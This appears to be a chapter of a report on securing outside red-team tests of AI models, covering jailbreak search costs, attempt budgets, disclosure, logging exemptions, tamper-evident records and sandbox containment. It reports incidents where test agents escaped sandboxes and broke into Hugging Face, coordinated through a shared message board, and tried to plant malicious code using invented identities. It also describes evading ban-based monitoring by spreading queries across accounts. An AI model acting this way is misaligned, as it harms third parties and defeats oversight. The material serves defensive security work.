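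Any customer can start a new chat, so testers gain no special advantage from a fresh conversation. But a real attacker can't return a company's network to its state before an alarm went off, or clear the flags from an account. If an agent breaks into a test network once in 400 fresh starts, the developer should know that the break-in is possible, but a criminal facing a defended network might get only one try. The tester should therefore report the success rate per fresh start as well as the fact that the attack eventually worked. Repeated runs also increase the chance that at least one escapes its sandbox.

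### Searches that learn from each reply

Unlike blind repetition, an adaptive search uses the model's replies to choose the next attempt, so its chance of success can rise as it goes on. If that happens, a forecast of success based on its early failures will be too low.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a fully automated jailbreak search against two deployed defences, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Its only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked an attempt. The institute then tried the resulting jailbreaks on difficult questions about biological misuse that the search had not used, and scored the answers by checking for specific technical details.

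| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best of 50 answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, with basic extra prompting | 660,000 for the search | $330 for the search | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

Only one attack had fully succeeded in more than 3,700 hours of earlier human red teaming against Anthropic's classifiers. Random search failed completely in the institute's experiments, even against basic classifiers. A tester who extrapolated from repeated random attempts would have judged these defences far stronger than they were.

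The dollar figures exclude most of the work. The search took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. The search also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. UK AISI expects that repeated flags would probably have closed a standard account. If each account had lasted for 50 queries, the attack on Anthropic's classifiers would have required 13,200 accounts, and with a $20 deposit on each, the attacker would have lost $264,000. The actual number of accounts would depend on how many queries the classifier flagged, but bans could clearly cost this attacker much more than the queries did.

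An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts so that no single account looks unusual. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because defences applied to one interaction at a time have trouble stopping such a search. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against it.

Weaker safeguards take much less effort to break. In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2026 with 1,500 candidate jailbreaks that combined publicly known techniques. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer specified the other 500. They first tested every candidate on 40 harmful requests, eight in each of five subject areas. They then tested those that succeeded on at least half the requests in an area on larger sets. A candidate counted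 as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of an area's 72 requests.

| Model | Found by random search, out of 1,000 | Found with expert guidance, out of 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

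*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives the $14,000 figure. It is a statistical lower bound on the price of a jailbreak, and such a jailbreak may not exist. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

Bans would do less to stop a jailbreak search on Grok 4.5 than to stop the UK AISI search, because about one random candidate in sixteen worked on Grok 4.5. Screening sixteen candidates on 40 requests each takes 640 prompts, or 13 accounts at 50 prompts each, and an expert would need fewer. With so few prompts, monitoring across requests has little evidence to use. The better remedy is to repair the safeguards, which FAR.AI considers feasible because other developers already run defences against every class of attack that worked.

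An attacker can also search for jailbreaks on a different model from the one it is targeting. Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained one language model to talk another into misusing its tools. Against an openly available Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded on 67% of extremely difficult tasks that it had not seen in training, compared with 1.7% before training. On the tasks it solved, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. The attacks also worked on models not used in training, with a success rate of 56% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An account limit of 50 attempts would block many of the untrained model's successes but hardly any of the trained one's. Monitoring across requests would not reveal the search either, because Google would see only the last few attempts and none of the training. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak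 Agents* (2025) argues that reasoning models can act as attackers without such training.

A large number of successes can be misleading too. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that a bigger collection of attacks may contain the same one repeated. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads.) Training on more such attacks even left agents easier to hijack. A developer that pays an automated tester per success will likely get many copies of one finding, so it should pay for distinct weaknesses.

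### From red-team effort to an attacker's cost

Developers need to know whether 660,000 queries, or a certain number of hours, is enough to deter attackers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the AI Security Institute's work, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, in line with the institute's 40-fold difference in effort. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Seven hours is a real improvement, but someone planning a mass-casualty attack may well be willing to spend that long.

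*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn such measurements into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little experience in the field and less than $30,000.

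Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm. Red teamers then try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer plots how many requests each red teamer has got the model to fulfil against the time they spent evading the safeguards.

The red teamers keep their accounts throughout, but the system notifies them each time it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate red team determines how much to add by measuring how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. If a red teamer works for 10 hours and receives eight would-be bans, and replacing an account takes 3 hours, the developer records 34 hours. This arrangement fills most of the gap that the ban exemption left in OpenAI's 2025 exercise. It also gives the red teamers a reason to avoid detection, as a criminal would have.

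The next step is to work out how far the safeguards delay an attacker. Let *Q* be the number of requests that a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and *E*(*r*) the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If *p*₀(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* with the unprotected model and *p*₁(*t*) the chance with the protected one, then

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*)

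The attacker makes the same progress, but later. A plan that needs 60 requests, at three a day, takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days in total, the attacker completes the plan on day 60.

Many attackers will have given up by then. The developer estimates the yearly risk as

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts at the harm in a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model leaves the risk that the model adds. If half of all attackers would work for 20 days but only one in twenty for 60, the 40-day delay removes most of the danger at that point in the plan.

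The estimate is useful only if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers who are more skilled than novices and have the same resources, including any jailbreaks for sale online. They would pay the red teamers well for success but give them no shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains if the model looks safe enough to release. The safeguards must also match those in the released product. Their hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, it also retrains them after every three fulfilled requests, because otherwise a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in one afternoon.

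Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they accept that the method struggles when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. Attackers' willingness to persist is especially hard to know, so experts have to estimate it by judgement. Even for the two strongest models, FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 is within the $30,000 that the safety case allows a novice. The leaderboard therefore shows that some models are much cheaper to attack than others, but it doesn't establish that novices are priced out.

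### Setting an attempt budget

A developer can replace "unlimited attempts" in the register with a number derived from the purpose of the test. Suppose Leila's firm wants to rule out a success rate above 1 in 10,000 on each of ten harmful requests. That takes 30,000 attempts per request, or 300,000 in all. An adaptive search needs a separate allowance, which the firm can base on earlier searches of the same type.

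The budget also has to define what counts as an attempt. Each candidate jailbreak in FAR.AI's test used 40 prompts in the first round, so 1,000 candidates meant at least 40,000 prompts for each model. Counting prompts is simplest, and the count should include every prompt Leila's overnight agent sends. The burden of a budget is mostly administrative, but a budget that is too small can stop a search just before it succeeds.

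Leila should be exempt from bans, but the system should still record each flag and each ban that a customer would have received. These records make the ban adjustment in Clymer and colleagues' method possible. They also ensure that anyone who steals her credential can't use it without adding to a total that the developer is watching. The developer can keep these counts without storing the text of the prompts, although the counts alone can't show what the user requested.

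The exemption should apply only at a separate endpoint reserved for testing, so that Leila's key gives no special access if someone copies it into an ordinary application. The endpoint also keeps her flagged prompts out of the statistics that the developer uses to detect real attackers. It costs money to run, and someone has to keep its safeguards identical to the product's, since a test of last month's classifier is weak evidence about today's. The endpoint can't test whether the developer would notice an attack hidden among millions of ordinary requests. To test that, the developer needs to run a short exercise on the live service and tell only a few of its staff.

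Before the test, the firm declares which subjects, hours and models it will use and roughly how fast it will send prompts. Software can then alert the developer when use departs from the plan. Leila's plan covers cybersecurity, so a run of biology questions at three in the morning should alert someone immediately. Honest testers will also set off alerts, because good red teamers follow unexpected leads. The developer should usually respond by phoning the firm, and suspend access immediately only when nobody can explain the activity.

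Large attempt budgets also create more grading work. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgement on 600 examples. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, 10,000 attempts with an attack that works once in 10,000 would produce about 230 false successes, and the grader might miss the real one. The sample contained unusually many apparent successes, so a run made up mostly of plain refusals would probably produce fewer false successes. The budget should still include time for a person to review the apparent successes.

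#### Do budgets make testers weaker than attackers?

A query limit could make a test less demanding than the threat it represents, because real attackers don't need anyone to approve their queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* points out that attackers can automate their attempts and run many in parallel. A limit of 100,000 queries would have ended either UK AISI search long before it finished, leaving the developer unaware of the weakness. Limited testing can also miss jailbreaks in practice. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but by early August somebody had found one that produced help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

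Letting testers request a larger query budget works if the answer comes quickly and the person who gives it has no interest in an early release. Otherwise a developer could keep the budget low, call the model robust and blame the deadline for the limited testing. The approver can judge each request against Clymer and colleagues' rule that red teamers need at least the resources of the attackers they represent. If a plausible attacker could make 660,000 queries, the developer needs a good reason to refuse a tester the same number.

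The objection also leaves out how much stronger a tester already is than an ordinary attacker. Leila doesn't lose her account, can see classifier scores and pays no deposits. An ordinary attacker might have to use up thousands of accounts to match 300,000 attempts made with those advantages.

An attempt budget works best as a point for review. The system could warn the testers and the developer at 80% and pause at 100%, and the approver could promise an answer within one working day. An agent that reaches the limit overnight may sit idle until morning, but that is a small loss in a two-week test. The final report should state the number of attempts, the type of search and any extension the developer refused. A finding of "no universal jailbreak in 300,000 adaptive attempts" is more useful than "no universal jailbreak" alone, which is hard to interpret.

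### After a jailbreak works

Anyone who obtains a working jailbreak can use it without repeating the search that found it. The tester should store it in an encrypted system open only to the few people who need to reproduce or repair it. The chat channel and shared results folder should contain a short description and a reference number instead of the jailbreak itself. Restricted storage slows down colleagues who could learn from the finding, but the developer can reduce the delay by giving them a summary of the weakness.

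Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks shows why storage matters. It rates a jailbreak on how much capability it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last factor, while a public one gets the full score. If a thief published Leila's transcript, the severity score could rise even though the model had not changed.

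UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its results before publication, withheld some details and did not release attack prompts or code. FAR.AI gave the affected companies an unredacted report. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can also request it by stating who they are and how they intend to use it. Each additional copy increases the risk of a leak, so few recipients should have the report until the developers have fixed the weaknesses.

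Testers should report a jailbreak on the day they find it. If they wait for the final report, a released model stays exposed for the rest of the test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an urgent repair. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

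The repair, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that less capable models could also do, so many customers faced extra refusals to close a minor gap. A severity score can help a developer decide whether a fix justifies the extra refusals. Anthropic is working on the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and Fortune (2026) reports that the plan includes a shared playbook for responding.

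Speed matters most for universal jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that gives itself one month to bring the risk back down. That is fast enough in their example simulation, where the risk takes three months to cross the danger threshold after a universal jailbreak appears. The figures are illustrative, and they say a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also keeps customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which also concerns the sister model Mythos 5, gives the need to investigate jailbreaks as the reason.

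Testers without a contract often have nobody to report a jailbreak to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Most existing bounty programmes require confidentiality agreements that can stop researchers from discussing a jailbreak even after the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 has no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

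Leila's firm can settle these questions before it starts. Its contract should name a person at the developer who is available at night and set a deadline for confirming receipt of the report. It should also let the firm warn other developers whose models have the same weakness, and tell government bodies where the danger justifies it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited period of secrecy, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers private. The budget should also cover retesting. After the developer fixes the weakness, Leila should rerun the original jailbreak and some variations of it, because a classifier that has learned to block one wording may miss another.

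## Keeping records when testers are exempt from logging

When a tester is exempt from logging, the developer keeps neither her prompts nor the model's replies. If someone stole her credential and used the model with its safeguards off, nobody could later find out what the thief had asked for or what the model had answered, unless some other record existed. An exemption from logging should therefore come with an agreement about who keeps which records instead.

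### Why testers ask for exemptions

Most exemptions exist to keep test questions out of later models' training data. If the questions ended up there, even by accident, the testing firm would have to replace them and could no longer compare new results with old ones.

Government testers have a stronger reason to be exempt from logging, which is to protect state secrets. CAISI will test models in classified environments, including models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). ExecutiveGov adds that evaluators from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists.

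Some unclassified material is also hazardous. A helpful-only model's answers may include working instructions for an attack, and each stored copy adds to the risk of theft. But an investigator would need to see those answers after a theft, so the hazard is a better reason to keep a few well-guarded copies than to keep none.

An evaluator may also not want the developer, which is the subject of its report, to watch its work. If the developer's staff could read prompts during the test, they could fix weaknesses one at a time or prepare a rebuttal before the evaluator had finished. The EU's code of practice treats such monitoring as a threat to the integrity of the evaluation. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the code may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside tests "without express permission from the evaluators".

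### Exemptions in practice

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how eight developers treated outside evaluators. Most of the information came from the companies themselves.

| Developer | Prompts and replies from outside evaluators |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators use zero data retention |
| OpenAI | Zero data retention on request, if technically feasible before release |
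| Google DeepMind | Not logged or kept, though evaluators share some by agreement |
| xAI | Not logged or kept |
| Z.ai | Not logged or kept |

The comparison listed no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. In an earlier survey from July (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI warned that zero data retention is not always possible for new models before release, when most of this testing happens. Z.ai, answering in July as Zhipu AI, said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep records.

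By November, Z.ai reported the most permissive combination of the five: helpful-only access, no limit on queries, and no record of prompts or replies. On logging, the survey covered only prompts and replies, so Z.ai may still have recorded who connected and how often.

Zero data retention also has exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to store data "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". A red teamer's prompts look like misuse, so the contract should specify whether that exception applies to the test. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* lists products that zero data retention doesn't cover, including the Files API, which stores uploads, and the Batch API, which processes many requests together. If Leila sent her 2,000 runs as a batch, she could leave the private tasks on the developer's servers while believing she had an exemption.

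Developers can change these terms. A recent change to Anthropic's retention rules applies only to organisations with zero data retention. An evaluator should therefore get written agreement that its terms will not change during the test.

### Content, metadata and administrative actions

A request to turn off logging is usually too broad because logs can cover content, metadata and administrative actions. Content is the text of prompts and replies, along with any files and written reasoning. Metadata shows who connected, when, to which model, how many requests they made and at what cost, without revealing the text. Administrative actions are changes to the access arrangement, such as opening an account, widening its permissions, turning off a classifier or granting the logging exemption.

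Developers can record what users do separately from when staff view users' content. Anthropic, for example, gives business customers a feed of their own API calls and administrative actions, and uses a different feature to notify them when its staff have looked at their content. Each of the usual reasons for exempting testers from logging justifies leaving out different information.

| Reason | Content | Metadata | Administrative actions |
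|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | Keep out of the developer's reach | Keep | Keep |
| Classified material | Government keeps it | Government keeps the detail, developer keeps totals | Keep, with sensitive details on the government's side |
| Hazardous material | Keep, in very few copies | Keep | Keep |
| Independence from the developer | Keep out of the developer's reach | Keep, but hide it from the team that built the model | Keep |

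Keeping test questions secret justifies a broad logging exemption for content, but almost none for metadata. A record that Leila sent 400 requests on Monday morning doesn't reveal what she asked. Exact prompt lengths could help someone who already has a question recognise it in the logs, so the developer can round the lengths.

Metadata is more sensitive in classified work, where an agency may not want the developer to know which of its specialists ran a test, or that they started testing a particular topic on a particular day. The agency can keep those details in its own protected system and give the developer only a daily total. Because several agencies may take part, the agreement should name the one that keeps the records.

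An evaluator that wants independence can reasonably object to the model's own team watching its metadata, since when and how much it uses the model might reveal its methods. The developer's security staff can still watch for theft if they don't pass the information on.

None of these reasons justifies exempting administrative actions from logging. A log entry showing that Leila's account gained access to the helpful-only model at 09:00, with the head of security's approval, contains nothing from her tasks. Without such entries, an insider could turn off logging, use the model and turn logging back on.

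The EU code is consistent with this division because it restricts the storage of inputs and outputs, but not of metadata or records of administrative actions. The code also warns that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of the incident, and calls on developers to document relevant information in advance. A developer can partly meet both demands by keeping full metadata.

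### METR's stolen key

Metadata can reveal a theft only if someone compares it with what the testers meant to do. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, and used it for three weeks before METR noticed (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. AI had written the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. Engineers call this failing open, meaning that the software lets everyone in when the check breaks. The system was open to the public for several days.

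METR suspects that the attacker found the server by looking through newly registered websites. The attacker asked an agent for the key it used to access an AI developer's models, and obtained it. The attacker also installed a separate key that let them return to the server. Over the next three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its large evaluations routinely use huge volumes of text and produce strange errors and rate-limit warnings, many of them spurious, so staff had grown used to this. Its usage dashboard did not show all users the data on requests that had hit a rate limit. And because METR wasn't paying, nothing naturally limited spending, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on this type of key.

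The key worked only for public models, so the attacker got free use of products that anyone can buy but no access to unprotected models. METR keeps its keys for unprotected models behind internal barriers. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or credentials, and METR believes that the attacker saw no sensitive information. Its security consultant, Calif, validated the findings.

METR puts zero-data-retention keys for public models in the less protected group with ordinary keys. That makes sense if METR groups keys by the secrets a thief could read with them. But a thief may prefer a key that leaves no transcript, so METR should monitor the metadata of those keys more closely. In its account, METR doesn't say whether the stolen key had zero data retention.

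### An alert tied to the test schedule

Spread evenly over 21 days, $600,000 is about $28,600 a day, or $1,200 an hour. Whether that stands out depends on how much use METR expected. The plan that an evaluator declares before a test can include its daily spending, valued at the normal price even if the credits are free. Suppose software alerts someone when a day's total reaches twice that amount. If the honest testers use exactly what they declared and a thief adds $28,600 a day from midnight, the results are:

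| Declared use per day | Alert threshold | Time until the alert | Value stolen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 1.6 hours | $1,900 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 7 hours | $8,500 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | 20 hours | $23,500 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | Never | All of it |

At the lower three levels, the alert would have gone off within a day, and the thief would have taken less than 4% of the actual total. At $50,000 a day, it would not have gone off, because the combined use of $78,600 stays under the threshold. An organisation that runs very large tests on one shared account could therefore miss a theft of this size even with an alert.

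Giving each test its own key solves most of this problem. A key with no test scheduled should have a declared use of zero, so an alert set at $500 would go off about 25 minutes after a thief began spending at this rate. The alert needs only metadata, so it works even for a tester with zero data retention.

OpenAI wants evaluators to describe the safeguard configuration they tested, the harness (the software that ran the model through the test) and the budget or effort allowed. A firm that writes this down before the test only has to add the dates, the hours and the key for each run to complete the schedule.

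METR gives only the total, so use may have been less even than this calculation assumes. Staff could also learn to ignore the alert if false alarms are frequent, as happened at METR with spurious errors. The person running the test should be able to update the schedule in a minute, and each change should be recorded as an administrative action. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible, cut down on meaningless alerts and begun monitoring for unusual use of keys.

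### Who keeps the content

Metadata can't show whether someone using Leila's key asked for a poem or a cyberattack. The developer may be able to accept that uncertainty for a public model with its safeguards on, but it needs a way to find out what someone asked a helpful-only model to do.

Neither the evaluator nor the developer will readily let the other hold the only copy of a transcript, because it contains both sides' secrets. The questions belong to the evaluator, and OpenAI's contract excerpts classify the outputs of unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. The main designs for keeping records differ in whom each side must trust.

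| Design | Who can read the content | Who could alter or delete the record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator keeps it | The evaluator's authorised staff | The evaluator's system administrators |
| Third party keeps it | The third party, and anyone the contract allows | The third party's system administrators |
| Sealed until an incident | Nobody, until enough keyholders agree | Whoever runs the storage could delete it, but could not secretly rewrite it if another party holds a fingerprint |
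| Metadata only | Nobody, because no content exists | The developer's system administrators could alter or delete the metadata |

#### Records held by the evaluator

The simplest design is for the evaluator to keep the records, since it needs the transcripts anyway to score the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators have policies for storing, moving and retaining them. But their ban on collecting outputs to train a copy of the model could cover such an archive, because it looks much like a training set. The contract should permit the archive for scoring and investigation, set a date for destroying it, and suspend destruction if an incident occurs.

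However, the evaluator's records have a serious gap, because its software can't record conversations that a thief starts from another computer. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting Leila's key only when the request comes through her firm's server. The firm and the developer should also compare totals. If the firm has transcripts of 2,000 runs and the developer's metadata shows 2,600, the two sides need to explain the other 600.

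An evaluator's archive also attracts attackers. In May 2026 METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to advanced models. They probed its public systems, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed an interface for querying the database behind its public transcript viewer. A bug in that interface could have revealed unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model output that should not have been in the database.

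An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had tested the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any private data. METR could reach that conclusion only because it had evidence of their activity. It has since expanded its logging of database queries and moved its public services to an environment separate from its internal systems.

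#### Third parties, sealed records and metadata alone

An audit firm or another independent body could hold the transcripts instead. It has less reason than the developer to train on the questions, and less reason than the evaluator to hide a tester's misconduct. But this arrangement gives attackers another store to target, and somebody has to pay for it. For classified tests, the independent body's staff would need security clearance.

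With a sealed record, the developer's system encrypts each prompt and reply as it passes through, stores the encrypted copy and discards the readable one. The evaluator still has to trust the developer to discard the readable copy, but zero data retention requires the same trust. Because the developer's system makes the record, it also includes the prompts and replies of a thief who connects from elsewhere.

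No one person should hold the decryption key. Software can split it among the developer, the evaluator and a third party so that any two of them are needed to open the record. The record then stays readable even if an evaluator under suspicion refuses to cooperate or one party destroys its share. Anthropic lets eligible organisations manage their own encryption keys, which protects their content but could let a dishonest customer make the evidence unreadable by destroying the key.

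The contract has to define an incident in advance. Otherwise a developer could invent one to read the test questions, or an evaluator could deny a real one. Reasonable triggers would include a lost credential, unexplained use, or evidence of real-world harm from a test. The parties should open only the records from the hours in question and log who read them. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* gives ordinary customers this type of log, listing each time Anthropic personnel manually view their prompts or replies.

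Keeping only metadata is the cheapest option and fully protects the testers' questions. It suits tests of public models with safeguards on, where the content of a stolen session would seldom justify the cost of a sealed store. Testing a helpful-only model needs a sealed record, made by the developer's system. The entry for zero data retention in Leila's register should therefore name the three keyholders and the date they will destroy the record if nothing has gone wrong.

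### Append-only logs

No matter who keeps the log, a system administrator could delete the entries that show their own misconduct. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or remove old ones. One way to build it is with storage that blocks all deletions until a set date.

Another is to link the entries so that any change becomes visible. A hash function turns a piece of data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it:

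*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Suppose entry 120 records that somebody turned off a classifier. If an administrator changes that entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

An administrator who controls the whole log could alter an entry and then recalculate all the fingerprints (hashes). The system should therefore send the latest fingerprint to the other party every hour. The developer can then hold a fingerprint of the evaluator's transcripts without being able to read them, and use it later to confirm that nobody has rewritten them. The developer might still guess a short prompt by fingerprinting likely questions until one matches, so the evaluator should add a long random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint.

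Linking log entries can't reveal activity that was never recorded because a tester avoided the logging system. The system should number its entries and write one every minute, even when nothing happens, so that gaps are obvious. It should also send each entry to a separate computer immediately, because an attacker who controls the test machine could otherwise delete entries before anyone had a copy.

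### Saving the old state before a reset

Resetting a sandbox can accidentally erase evidence. Leila's script wipes the sandbox after each of her 2,000 runs. If the model reached a real system during run 731, the files it created and the record of the commands it ran might be gone seconds later. By the time that system's owner complained, the script would have reset the sandbox hundreds more times.

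The script should therefore stop the run, copy the sandbox's disk and, where possible, its memory, and record the copy's fingerprint in the append-only log before it resets the machine. If the copy fails, the script should delay the reset. Before resetting a conversation, it should save the transcript. If a tester has fine-tuned the model, the developer should save the altered version, or the data and settings needed to recreate it, before restoring the original.

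METR followed this order after its March incident. It stopped the compromised server, then imaged it, making a complete copy for investigators. It also imaged the researcher's laptop before wiping it. If staff had deleted the server to stop the theft, they would have found it much harder to establish that the attacker had taken only one key.

Full copies of 2,000 sandboxes could take up a lot of storage. Every sandbox began in the same state, so the script can save only what changed during each run. If the changes average 200 megabytes, the whole test needs 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The firm could keep everything for 90 days and then keep only the runs that set off an alert.

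These copies need as much protection as the transcripts because they may contain private tasks, working attacks or live keys. They should go into the sealed store, and the script that creates them should not have permission to delete them. The model still needs live monitoring, since a saved disk only helps after the event. At the end of the first week, the infrastructure manager should check that the saved copies open before confirming that Leila's sandboxes are gone.

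## Containing tests that run with safeguards reduced

In mid-2026, models acted against real people and organisations during tests run by OpenAI, AISI and Irregular, a security company that builds cyber evaluations for AI developers. The models lacked the cyber classifiers that protect released products, so containing them depended almost entirely on the test environment and whoever was monitoring it.

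### What a sandbox must block

Classifiers restrict what a model may do, including on systems that its sandbox lets it reach. If a released model tries to attack a website, a classifier may block the attempt even though the network is open. Testers who switch off the classifiers lose that protection, so a gap in the sandbox that was tolerable before can become dangerous.

A sandbox for cyber tests has to cut the model off from the internet, from the tester's other systems and from the machine that hosts the sandbox. It also has to keep runs separate, because if one run can leave files or passwords where later runs will find them, the model can continue a single long attempt across many short runs.

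Network access is the most obvious way to weaken a sandbox, but a shared internal service can also weaken it. Suppose a sandbox has no internet connection but can download software from a company server that can fetch files from the internet. A flaw in that server then gives the model an indirect connection. Stored credentials add to the danger, because a key the model can read may also work on systems unrelated to the test.

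### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

OpenAI's technical report on the incident covers two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could download software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and many used the same credential for it.

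| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and around this time an internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, and they let it continue |
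| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity takes the service down; responders find the compromise and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
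| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

The agents were looking for the answers to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, obtained credentials for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts and software belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

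The alert of 27 June was accurate, and staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but hacking is expected in a hacking test, so an alert may seem harmless once someone has traced it to one. Here, though, the agents were attacking a service that was not their target. Staff had two weeks in which stopping the run could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

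The response in early July fixed too little. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. But the sandboxes could still reach the service, and within about a day of the restart, agents exploited a different flaw to get through it again. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't know how significant the messages between agents were, although responders had described the message board on 27 June.

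### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

The evaluation in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises) over 122 runs with seven models. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's own systems, but AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable attacker would. AISI had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers.

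In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another person opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to technical material that software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

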